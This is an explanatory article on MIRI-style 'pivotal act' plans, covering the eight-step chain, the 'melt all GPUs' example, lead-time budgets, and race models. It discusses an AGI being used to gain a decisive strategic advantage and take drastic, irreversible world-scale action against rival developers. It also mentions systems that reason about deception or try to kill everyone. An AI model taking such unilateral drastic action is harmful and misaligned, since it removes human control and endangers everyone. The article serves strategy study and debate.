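# How pivotal-act plans depended on one clearly leading AGI project

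## The plan and its terms

In writing about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a pivotal act is an action that changes the world enough to settle the outcome for the better, or at least make a good outcome far more likely. Most discussion concerns a narrower version, in which one organisation builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, gets it to do what its builders intend, and uses it to stop anyone else from building an AGI that would destroy the world. The idea comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that he co-founded. Its best-known statement is a chain of eight steps that MIRI (2017) published in a fundraising post. Getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its builders intend is called alignment, and MIRI's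 writers have long thought it very hard.

### Why one safe AGI would not be enough

Even if one laboratory solves alignment for its own system, some others will take less care. In *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, a set of slides from his time at Oxford, Dewey (2014) argued that a single use of a system that rapidly improves itself to superintelligence might do no harm, but that a catastrophic accident becomes likely over many uses.

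*Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (Dewey, 2015) argues that if every AI project carries some risk of existential catastrophe, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk. (A fast takeoff is a quick passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI.) Suppose, for illustration, that each project has an independent one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that *n* projects all avoid one is 0.9 to the power *n*, which is about 35 percent for ten projects and 12 percent for twenty. If one of the ten makes its own system perfectly safe, the chance of survival rises only from 35 percent to 39. For any fixed risk above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero as projects keep coming. Making one project safe therefore barely helps unless that project also does something about the others.

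*Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, distinguishes local from global solutions. A local solution, such as alignment, makes one AI safe. A global solution ensures that no AI on Earth is dangerous.

Dewey found four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk:

- international coordination;
- a sovereign AI, that is, a system that acts on its own authority with a broad mandate;
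- an AI-empowered project, in which a group of people uses powerful AI to do the job;
- some other decisive technological advantage.

All of these strategies except international coordination appear to put one actor, human or artificial, well ahead of everybody else. This position is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that the actor has enough power to get its way against all others combined. Dewey added that a strategy must still work if governments nationalise, regulate or restrict AI projects, and must allow for the many projects that cannot or will not pay to solve the control problem.

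### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky's term "pivotal act" dates from 2015, when it appeared on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as an act that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The word "pivotal" originally covered disasters too, but researchers repeatedly found they had no precise way to talk about winning moves in particular. By late 2021 they had narrowed it to good events that upset the current gameboard, while the bad events were still called existential catastrophes.

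The entry describes the term as "guarded" because Yudkowsky expected people to stretch it and defined it to resist that. A researcher whose project turns out to matter less than hoped will be tempted to argue that it is still relevant in some indirect way. One of Yudkowsky's examples of something that doesn't qualify is an AI so tightly confined that it can only confirm whether certain pre-chosen mathematical theorems are provable. It might advance mathematics, and mathematics might help alignment research, but it would be one input among very many, and the race to build AGI would continue as before. A cure for cancer and a paper on robot cars and unemployed truckers are excluded for the same reason.

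Yudkowsky illustrates the threshold roughly with a card game in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for fatal. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red is pivotal, although the game goes on. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is highly desirable but not pivotal. A card that slows the deal by 1 percent is not pivotal either. Yudkowsky gives no cut-off between these cases, and he concedes that this qualitative sorting would be unnecessary if anyone could put solid numbers on each action's effect.

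The definition doesn't mention rivals, and several of Arbital's examples leave them alone. In one, a limited AI works out how to scan human brains and run them as software, and its operators upload fifty researchers at ten thousand times normal speed. A single day outside gives the researchers about 27 years of work. They might still fail to solve alignment, but the act is pivotal because they would be working much faster than the rest of the world. Another example is raising human intelligence until the best enhanced people are significantly smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones, which need not involve an AGI. A third is preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, possibly only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage. Most later argument has been about this third example, and "pivotal act" has that sense from here on unless the context shows otherwise.

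The guard did not work very well. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a forum post from 2022, the term spread only after 2020, and many people picked it up from context without reading the entry. They then applied it to anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. One reply to the post argues that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a plan for turning the extra years into a lasting win. For example, a six-year delay is enough if the plan is sure to succeed provided humanity survives six years past the first AGI. Without such a plan, the delay only postpones the problem.

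### MIRI's chain of eight steps

In the 2017 post, MIRI worked backwards to explain what it wanted money for. It started from the outcome it wanted, asked how that outcome was most likely to come about, and repeated the question until it reached something people could do at the time.

Step 1 is a good long-run future that takes all sentient beings into account. MIRI held that nobody could yet say with confidence what such a future looks like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in a favourite version would probably get both the goal and the execution wrong. Step 2 is therefore a stable period in which people can gain the judgement and knowledge to decide well, and researchers might fully solve alignment for autonomous AGI.

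A stable period cannot start while any of several groups might end the world by accident. Step 3 is therefore to end the acute risk period, the time during which some actor could cause an existential catastrophe with AGI and nothing reliably prevents it. Dewey calls this the risk period. Decisions about the far future come later because MIRI expected that people who make irreversible choices about it under severe time pressure would make catastrophic ones.

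In Step 4 of the 2017 chain, a risk-mitigating technology ends the emergency. MIRI believed that a number of plausible future technologies could do this but did not say which. The chain requires a new technology, whereas Dewey treated international coordination as a strategy in its own right, alongside the technological routes.

In step 5, MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the risk period, so AGI itself was the most likely source of that technology. This would be task-directed AGI, built to carry out limited, specified tasks and not to pursue open-ended goals. If early AGI could be used safely at all, a project could have it automate a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks, enough to end the risk period. The post calls such a group an "AI-empowered project", Dewey's phrase for the third of his strategies. MIRI left open who this would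 be, and thought that anyone from a small startup to a large multinational collaboration might build AGI first.

The goal in step 6 is minimal aligned AGI, an aligned system with only the capabilities it needs to end the acute risk period, because alignment is hard and every additional ability makes it harder. "Task-directed" and "minimal" can naturally be read as describing the same system, with "task-directed" referring to how it uses its abilities and "minimal" to how many it has.

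Step 7a is for the right kind of project to have a technological edge, and step 7b is for that project to understand its system's inner workings while building it. Its developers should be able to explain what all of the AGI-grade computation is doing, much as a security engineer can explain why a program has no unforeseen holes, and they should modify the system only in ways that preserve this ability. Such understanding is hard to add to a finished design, so step 8 is for leading researchers to steer early towards kinds of AGI that are easy to understand and align. MIRI did not expect most approaches to be alignable after the fact "without long, multi-year delays".

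That last remark connects step 8 to step 7a. A project that picked an opaque design would have to spend those years while its rivals kept working, and only one far ahead could do that without being overtaken.

### The project that has to lead

The lead is the time between the first project reaching a given capability and the next actor reaching it. In step 7a, MIRI calls for a "large enough lead" that the project can spend "a substantial amount of time" on its safety work. A project that is a week ahead has to either skip the safety work or be overtaken by somebody who did skip it, however good its intentions. The lead needed depends on how long the safety work takes, and MIRI's people later gave figures.

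Being ahead was not sufficient, since a careless leader is only the first to cause the accident. MIRI wanted the leader to be what it called operationally adequate, and named seven properties:

- strong operational security, or opsec, meaning protection of code, model weights and ideas against theft and leaks;
- research closure, the ability to keep ideas and code from being shared by default;
- trustworthy command;
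- a commitment to the common good;
- security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could fail and trusting it only when there is a positive argument that it won't;
- the necessary level of resources;
- heavy priority for alignment work.

Two of these are unclear on their own, and MIRI later explained them in a reply under a forum post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. Trustworthy command meant, among other things, that the whole chain of command understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is, and that non-technical managers can't interfere or object if the technical leaders need to delete the code base or abandon the project. Commitment to the common good meant caring about the welfare of people alive now as well as the far future, and having enough moral humility not to carry out every idea that sounds good. A month before the fundraiser, Yudkowsky had written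 a longer treatment, which MIRI eventually released as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*.

MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all the conditions, though it saw various ways in which projects could reach the threshold.

That admission makes sense because MIRI was reasoning from a good outcome back to its most likely cause. A doctor can say that if a certain patient survives, a transplant will probably be the reason, without expecting a donor to turn up. In the same way, MIRI could hold that if things go well, the most likely explanation is an adequate project with a large lead, without predicting that such a project would exist. It called the chain its "mainline" success scenario, and a footnote mentions other, less probable paths that still deserved some of the world's effort. Because the plan requires a lead but does not predict one, evidence that no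 leader has emerged does not refute the chain. It does make success by that route less likely, which is a worse problem for anyone relying on the plan.

### Two misreadings

Some readers thought the eight steps were MIRI's own plan to build the AGI and carry out the act. The mistake was understandable, since Turchin and Denkenberger recall that in the 2000s the institute planned to create the first "Friendly AI", before it turned to research for others to use. By 2017 it described its own part as step 8. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* corrects the misreading, explaining that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen, given a good outcome, and that the institute was trying to understand alignment well enough that AGI developers could later choose better designs.

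Some readers took "minimal aligned AGI" to mean "minimally aligned AGI" and concluded that MIRI recommended doing the bare minimum of safety work and then deploying immediately. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and also give it as few capabilities as possible. Limiting capabilities did not justify doing less safety work, because a good plan should work, or fail safely, even if the system turns out much smarter than intended. When someone asked about running an imperfectly aligned system at a scale small enough for it to behave safely, the answer was that a project relying heavily on this for its first AGI is probably in a very bad state. MIRI preferred a system that never searches for dangerous solutions to one that searches for them and fails for lack of hardware.

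### Melting the GPUs

The 2017 chain does not specify the act. Yudkowsky later supplied the example usually quoted as "burn all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which developers train and run most AI systems. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher more hopeful about alignment than Yudkowsky, discussed the example with him on 5 September 2021, in a long written conversation on a chat server that MIRI had set up.

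Even if many social difficulties went well, Yudkowsky expected a period of only three months to two years in which very few actors had AGI and could choose not to scale it up to a lethal level. After that, too many people would have code that would destroy the world once somebody turned up its intelligence. (Releasing an AGI as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would give everyone access at once.) So the first actor "or actors" had to do something with their AGI before that period ended. This is slightly looser than the 2017 text, since a handful of restrained leaders would be enough.

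The act also had to be beyond present human means. Yudkowsky argued that if it did not take superintelligence, people could do it now, and he knew of no pivotal act they could do now. The hoped-for exception was a "weak pivotal act", which an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out, but he came to reject that possibility.

His illustration was to have the AGI build self-replicating nanoscale machines that work in the open air and use them only to melt every GPU. He did not propose doing this, partly because it is a poor choice on technical grounds. The machines would have to cope with the outdoor world, so aligning the system that designs them would take an enormous amount of work. He thought a different act would be easier to align, but he did not name it. That act, like every act strong enough to count, lay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can propose in politics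 without being dismissed. With the GPU example, he could tell anyone who was outraged, "Don't worry, I don't actually plan on doing that," while still showing how much power an act needs and how unacceptable it will sound.

The disclaimer seems sincere, but it applies only to the example. Yudkowsky still thought that somebody would have to do something comparably drastic.

Ngo suggested a gentler candidate, an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than the nanomachines, because a system that solves alignment has to reason in great detail about writing AI code and about human psychology. He wanted an early AGI kept away from both subjects, and considered engineering nanosystems lethal but less so. He said that if an AI that only proved theorems could somehow save the world, that line of research would immediately take precedence over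 everything else. But nobody knows what theorem to ask for, which is also the problem with the locked-up theorem prover in the Arbital entry.

### Whether there has to be an act

Some people who accept the danger reject the pivotal-act frame. In the discussion under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, one critic recommended dropping the term because it pushes people towards heroic interventions, when complex systems mostly become safe in other ways. A heroic team of firefighters may once prevent a disaster at a nuclear power plant, but most of the plant's safety comes from designers who intervene at many points and add layers of defence that stop one failure from spreading. On this view, many small changes can add up, and the turn towards a good future might include no event that anyone recognises as decisive at the time.

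A defender of the term replied that these are generalities about complex systems, and that AGI has to be judged on its own details. The defender argued that if AGI destroys the world by default, somebody has to deliberately prevent it, and thought that humanity would die unless it used some new technology to stop AGI from proliferating. The defender also answered the complaint that pivotal acts look impossibly hard, saying that vague plans look easier only because nobody has spelled out their steps.

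The critic thought developers would more likely than not come to want parts of alignment for commercial reasons as systems grew more powerful, because aligned systems perform better and alignment tools help in building competitive products. The critic did not claim that this incentive would be enough, but if it became strong enough in combination with other pressures, safety could improve across many companies at once, and it would matter little which one was ahead. The defender did not expect this to happen, and in that case someone has to have the new technology before the others have their own AGI.

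## How much lead the plan needed

Anyone who wants to carry out a pivotal act has to make an AGI safe and then use it, all before another actor can cause a catastrophe with an AGI of its own. The lead is therefore a budget of time. Let *S* be the time the leading project still has to spend on safety once it could, by being reckless, build something that destroys the world. Let *A* be the time it needs to prepare and carry out the act, and *G* the gap before somebody else could cause the catastrophe. The plan works only if

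*S* + *A* < *G*

If the safety work takes 12 months and the pivotal act then takes 3, the leading project needs a lead of at least 15 months. With a 24-month lead, it finishes with 9 months to spare. With a 3-month lead, it has done only a quarter of the safety work when its rival catches up.

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions from a mostly anonymous group in an online chat, and one guest put almost the same condition to him. The guest supposed that the nearest competitor is at most *N* years behind, with *N* below two, and that building an aligned AGI takes longer than *N* years even for a project that could already build an unaligned one. Some competitor that doesn't care about safety then builds the unaligned AGI first. This version leaves out *A*, and that omission is harmless only if the act is quick. Yudkowsky did not dispute the summary and went on to describe how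 he expected events to go.

In his description, *G* does not always end when a second project gets AGI. He thought DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would get AGI first, and that another group would have it about a year later unless somebody stole the code immediately. If that group were Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff had recently founded, he could imagine it also choosing not to scale up. But within two years the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, home hobbyists and intelligence agencies that steal code from one another, and he did not see how the world could survive that. Even if the first three groups held back, he expected the fourth not to. So the lead that matters lasts until a group that won't hold back gets AGI, and an agreement among the leaders can extend it only until a group outside the agreement gets there.

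*S* needs the same care, because it covers only the safety work that a project can't finish before the clock starts. A project that has spent years steering towards a design it understands, as step 8 of the 2017 chain calls for, has less of this work left when the dangerous period begins. If another design causes the multi-year delay that MIRI warned of, and *S* is 36 months, a two-year lead is a year too short, even without counting the time needed for the act.

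### Why the safety work takes so long

In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) gave a rough estimate of how much longer a careful AGI project would take than a reckless one. He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One takes every possible shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 percent. He proposed that the careful project would normally need at least 50 percent more time or two more years, whichever is less. If the reckless project takes one year, the careful one needs at least six more months, and if the reckless project takes four years or longer, the careful one needs at least two more years.

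The extra time comes from several precautions. Developers can't use a huge opaque network in a part of the system they need to understand. If people review every major decision the system makes, the work goes no faster than the reviewers do. Before using the system, the team talks with it at length about what it expects to happen, while other programmers slow the system down and inspect its reasoning. When something unexplained happens, the team stops to find out why, whereas a careless team would try patches until the program ran again.

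Yudkowsky supported the figure mainly with comparisons to other engineering, such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch, or NASA software that is nearly free of errors but costs a hundred times as much per line as usual. These comparisons make it plausible that strict safety requirements are expensive. They are weaker evidence about how much time the requirements add, since an organisation can often improve quality by hiring more people to check different parts at once. It can't do that when each step depends on the last, for example when a team has to retrain a system and study the result before it knows what to fix next. Only this sequential work has to fit into the lead, and nobody has measured how long it would take for an AGI.

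In July 2017 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote a list that MIRI later released as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. It concerns an imaginary company, DeepAI, that has pushed towards AGI as fast as it reasonably could. Its system is not yet dangerous, but the company could have it improving itself recursively within a year if it stopped caring about consequences. Soares asked what the team might discover that would make it stop and redesign, recode or retrain large parts of the system.

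The team might want alarms that go off when the system thinks about something forbidden, but nobody can read its internal reasoning well enough to build them. It might bar the system from reasoning about how to deceive people, and find that the system can no longer ask its programmers clarifying questions. Or the team might be unable to point the system at a new goal, because the system learned its skills from huge numbers of scored examples and nobody has such examples for a machine that has never existed. Soares thought that several of these repairs would take many months each. For example, three five-month repairs done one after another would take 15 months.

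One entry on the list links *S* to *A*: the team discovers late that its chosen act needs something it can't safely allow, such as detailed modelling of human psychology, so it has to choose another act and rebuild the system for it. A project therefore can't set the two parts of its budget separately.

Soares came to regret how narrow the list was. When MIRI released it, he added that the real difficulty would come earlier and be more embarrassing. He expected developers to have a vast array of numbers and some crude tools for looking inside. The tools would indicate that the system was trying to kill everyone, and nobody would know how to change that. If he is right, the problem is worse than a large *S*, because the team could not tell how long a repair would take or whether it could make one. Rival developers would still be a danger, but a longer lead would help only if the team had some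 idea how to use it.

### The figures from 2017 to 2022

In November 2017 Yudkowsky in effect gave a minimum for *S*. In the scenario he thought most likely, a project unavoidably spends at least a year with a system that it can't yet align well enough for even a minimal pivotal act. During that year, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world immediately. He worried so much about leaks because a thief would not have to spend that year on alignment.

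In his summary, a good project needs enough resources for a lead of a year or more over less cautious competitors. But he set a higher bar when he graded levels of performance. He rated a project as merely "improving" if it could reach an unusual goal a year or more ahead of the field, provided that DeepMind didn't try first. To be "adequate", it had to be two years ahead of everyone, with no obvious way for competitors to catch up even if they concentrated on the same goal. He rated a single worldwide project that could spend an extra ten years or more on alignment as "unrealistic", and advised people not to try to create one because they would probably end up with a more dangerous competitor under bad leadership.

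The two lead figures from 2017 look inconsistent, but he might have wanted the larger one to leave time for the act. If the safety work takes at least 12 months, a 12-month lead leaves no time for the act, and a two-year lead leaves at most a year.

In 2021, Yudkowsky expected the leader to have between three months and two years, even in the best case he and Ngo discussed. The other chat from that month helps explain why the range is so wide. Yudkowsky said that if developers started keeping secrets only in the last months, when everyone could see AGI coming, nearly all the ingredients would already be public and the next group would need about three more months. He used two years for a developer that had kept its technology from spreading.

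In 2022 Yudkowsky stated the limit differently, writing that five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading actor can.

| When | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | At least 50% longer, or two years, whichever is less | Extra time for a careful project |
| November 2017 | At least 1 year | Time with a dangerous system that is not yet alignable for the act (*S*) |
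| November 2017 | 1 year or more; 2 years "adequate" | Lead the project should have |
| September 2021 | 3 months to 2 years | Time with very few AGI actors, at best (*G*) |
| 2022 | Five more capable actors within 2 years | How fast rivals arrive (*G*) |

The 2017 figures are mostly about the lead a project needs, and the later ones are about the lead it can expect. They are consistent, but together they are discouraging. If the safety work takes a year, any lead under 12 months is too short even if the act takes no time, so only the upper part of the 2021 range could be enough. The 24 months that counted as an "adequate" lead in 2017 had become the most that Yudkowsky hoped for. He said in the same chat that even a builder with two years to work would need a miracle in alignment research, and that the miracle would still take time to put into practice.

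It is harder to work out from the 2022 figure how long the leader would have before the first rival arrived. If the five rivals arrived at random times during the two years, the first would arrive after four months on average, and the chance that none would arrive in the first year would be one in 32. But if four of them arrived near the end, as in his 2021 sketch, the leader could still have a year or more.

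The repeated numbers don't confirm one another, because they all come from Yudkowsky and his colleague Soares, and they are judgements in round units. They also count from different moments. Yudkowsky's one-year minimum begins when the system could immediately become lethal, so a rival who reaches the same point is already a danger. DeepAI's system is at an earlier stage, and a rival that matched it would need up to another year of reckless work to become dangerous. A one-year lead could therefore give DeepAI nearly two years before the rival became a danger, although some of the safety work would also start earlier.

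More recent writing has kept lead as the main variable but treats the requirement as less fixed. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted strategies by how much political will each requires and how much time for safety work it would give. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years, and a determined US government one to three. A leading company acting mostly alone might have two to nine months, which it would use to prepare a quick and fairly rough handover of the work to AI systems. With an *S* of 12 months and an *A* of 3, even nine months is six months too short. Greenblatt's plans fit the safety work to the time available, so a shorter lead means worse safety work and greater risk rather than certain failure below a fixed cut-off. That seems more realistic, but a project with three months could use it as an excuse to go ahead, which MIRI's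 version does not allow.

### Why the number of rivals matters

The leader needs every rival to be late. Suppose, for illustration, that *n* rivals each reach dangerous capability at an independent, uniformly random time in the five years after the leader does. Each rival has a four-in-five chance of arriving after the first year, so the leader gets a clear year with probability 0.8 to the power *n*. The first rival arrives after 5/(*n* + 1) years on average, because the *n* random times divide the five years into *n* + 1 intervals of equal average length. The chance of a 15-month lead, the minimum in the example with *S* at 12 and *A* at 3, is 0.75 to the power *n*, and the chance of a 24-month lead is 0.6 to the power *n*.

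| Rivals | Average first gap | Chance of at least 12 months | Chance of at least 15 months | Chance of at least 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 months | 64% | 56% | 36% |
| 5 | 10 months | 33% | 24% | 8% |
| 10 | 5.5 months | 11% | 6% | 0.6% |

The chance of a clear year falls as rivals are added, even if none of them is any faster, because the earliest of ten random dates usually comes sooner than the earliest of two. In this example, it drops below one half at four rivals. A plan that requires a long lead therefore also requires few competitors.

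In reality, arrival times would not be independent, because developers read the same papers, hire from one another, buy similar chips and use many of the same training methods. If a shared method brings AGI within reach, the leader and its rivals will probably all arrive close together, and the first gap could be a few months however many rivals there are. But if the leader alone has some essential idea that ten rivals all need, they behave more like one rival than ten. The first gap is then longer than the table suggests, but all ten rivals arrive together at the end of it. How much clustering hurts the plan therefore depends on whether the leader's position comes from something its rivals already share.

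Dewey's argument about accumulating risk gives a second reason to worry about the number of actors. With the same illustrative risk of 10 percent for each actor, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 41 percent with five actors and 65 percent with ten. But if all ten use the same method, and it is either safe for everybody or fatal for everybody, they carry little more risk than one actor would.

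The two illustrations combined show how much the leader's chances depend on the rivals' behaviour. Suppose ten rivals arrive at random over five years and the leader needs 15 months. If any arrival is certain to be fatal, the leader finishes in time in only 6 percent of cases. If each arrival carries a 10 percent risk of immediate catastrophe, the leader finishes in time in 78 percent. Yudkowsky's view of the later arrivals was close to the first assumption. Someone who thinks most developers would be fairly careful can accept the rest of the model and still conclude that a lead of a few months is quite useful. That person would also have less reason to want a drastic act, at least until the number of actors had grown.

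### What racing does to the leader

In the scenarios so far, the leader decides how long to spend on safety and then either has that much time or doesn't. Close competition may also change how long the leader decides to spend. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky described builders who fear that an arms race will start very soon if they wait, so they push their system too far, too early, and everybody dies, even though no rival has done anything yet.

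*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this kind of pressure. The three wrote it at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, four years before MIRI published its chain.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more the race depends on capability and the less a team gains by taking fewer precautions.

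Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Take first the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e* to it, so its gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is that it might have won anyway and has now made its own AI more dangerous, which is worth *ε*/*n*. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost, and so

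*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

for as long as *μ* is below *en*. Above that point every team chooses complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. Doubling the number of teams halves the safety level, since each team then has less chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks.

The case most relevant to the lead is the one in which every team knows every team's capability. The strongest team wins, and for a given level of enmity between teams, *e*, its safety level depends only on its lead over the second team, Δ. That level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes enough precautions to have a 30 percent chance of success. If it took more, the second team could beat it by abandoning most of its own precautions. At half that enmity, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, because the second team would now rather see the leader succeed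 than win by taking such risks.

More teams make leads smaller here for the same reason as in the arrival table. The average difference between the best and second-best of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1). With *μ* = 2 and full enmity, the authors' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
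| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

In all three columns, risk rises with the number of teams, and with only two teams it also rises with the amount of information. Armstrong and colleagues found the information effect surprising. A team that doesn't know its own capability has to choose one safety level whether it is strong or weak, while a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When all teams know each other's capabilities, even a strong team has to cut corners if another is close behind it. In the model, ignorance is always at least as safe as either private or public knowledge. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, though. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and enmity at one half, the chance of disaster is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when both know both capabilities.

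Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At an enmity of one half and *μ* = 5, the chance of disaster is about 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. When skill matters less, adding teams raises the risk again. With *μ* = 1 and the same enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 56 percent with two teams to 72 percent with five.

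The model adds a reason to doubt that a pivotal-act project with a small lead would spend the necessary time on safety, whatever it had promised. Yudkowsky's demand for a real commitment to the common good can be read as a demand for leaders with low enmity, and in the model a team with no enmity takes full precautions. But the model gives every team the same enmity, so it can't represent one conscientious project among hostile ones, which is the situation MIRI had in mind. The paper suggests building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. It also recommends directing research towards technical approaches in which cutting corners gains little. That resembles step 8 of MIRI's chain, though MIRI wanted designs that people could understand.

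Armstrong and colleagues listed several simplifications in their model. Real teams have fuzzy information about one another, feel more hostile towards some rivals than others, and are unsure how safe their own precautions are. Real races also unfold step by step, while the model goes straight to the equilibrium. The model also assumes that the race ends when the first team wins and that nothing dangerous happens afterwards if that team's AI is a success, which matters a great deal for pivotal acts. In effect, the winner completes a pivotal act instantly. All the risk in the model comes from the winner's carelessness, whereas *G* matters because of the actors who come later. A careful winner with a short lead is safe in the model but may act too late to stop those actors in the real world.

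The model also assumes that all safety work hurts a team's chances of winning the race. If some of that work makes a product more useful, as the critic of pivotal acts quoted in the previous section expected, a team would do that part even in a close race and would feel pressure to skip only the rest. Finally, the model sets each team's capability once, at random, so a lead can neither grow nor shrink, whereas much of the early thinking about AGI supposed that a small lead could grow very quickly.

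## Where the lead was expected to come from

Writers on AGI described two main ways one project could get far ahead. It might gather more researchers, more computing power and better unpublished ideas than any other project. Or it might need only a small head start, because an AI that improves AI would widen the lead.

### Researchers, computing power and unpublished ideas

In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that a lead of a year or more would take some mix of computing power, researchers' labour and "closed insights", or ideas unknown outside the project. He thought DeepMind was the obvious candidate for a two-year lead, because it had a large number of superior people and tools it did not share. He guessed that the US National Security Agency, if it entered the field immediately, would rate only "improving", his lower grade for resources.

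As Yudkowsky understood it, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had been deliberately building this kind of lead until Elon Musk ruined it. Musk co-founded OpenAI, and in December 2015 he apparently wanted to release superhumanly capable AI as open source. Yudkowsky blamed him for starting an "openness fad" and an arms race, which had "probably got us all killed".

The accusation depends on Yudkowsky's reading of what Hassabis intended, and Yudkowsky's own assessment of DeepMind gives a reason to doubt it. He thought DeepMind still needed to keep more of its research private to maintain and extend its advantages, so it was choosing to give some of them away. Even without OpenAI, DeepMind's publications would have taught other companies how to follow it.

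Keeping ideas secret matters because copying them takes less work than discovering them. Yudkowsky expected that if a project's key ideas and lessons leaked, outsiders who skipped its safeguards could build a world-destroying AGI with a tenth of the labour and in less time. Computing power is harder to steal, but a rival with enough money can buy its own.

MIRI did not settle which of these advantages would matter. It left open how large the builder would be, because that depended on how much capital early systems needed and on whether AGI came early or late in the life of a research paradigm. The plan did not depend on AGI being expensive. If a startup could build it, cost would not keep rivals out, and the leader would have to know something they did not.

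A lead is harder to keep if AGI is cheap to build, though. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-developed the racing model, argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a small project is more likely to make the final breakthrough if researchers have published most of the earlier progress. But other small groups can read the same publications, so a lone leader would need a key idea that the others lacked. Yudkowsky thought in 2021 that such an idea might remain to be found, since he suspected that developers would not reach true AGI just by adding layers to their networks.

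### From a head start to dominance

Bostrom's book also has the best-known argument that a modest lead could become a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* credits him with the term, by which he meant complete world domination. People who want the United States to win a race for AGI usually use other terms. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons.

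Bostrom began with the speed of takeoff. He wrote the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first this effort comes from the project's staff and from outside research the project can use. Later the system itself may contribute more than both combined, a point Bostrom called the crossover. From then on, every improvement also increases the effort available for the next one.

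In one of Bostrom's illustrations, outside effort doubles the system's capability every 18 months until the crossover. After that, the AI adds its own effort while recalcitrance keeps falling, so the next doubling takes only 7.5 months and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. Bostrom offered this as one possible trajectory and expected physical limits to stop it eventually.

Bostrom had several reasons for thinking that recalcitrance might be low near the human level. A machine that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old could get through a great library in weeks. Enough computers might already exist to run vast numbers of copies. Or developers might lack a single idea, and on finding it jump from below human level to far above. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls this last possibility grossly implausible, because AI research has advanced slowly but steadily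 for 60 years and human intelligence has a great many parts. That is a fair objection to the single missing idea, but it does not address the spare computers. Bostrom also noted that the first human-level system might come from a large project using supercomputers that would be expensive to multiply, so a slow takeoff was possible.

The length of the takeoff matters because the follower may begin its own before the leader finishes. *Superintelligence 6*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives his categories as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. To see how long followers usually take, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, though his figures are very approximate.

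| Technology | Lag between leader and nearest follower |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 months |

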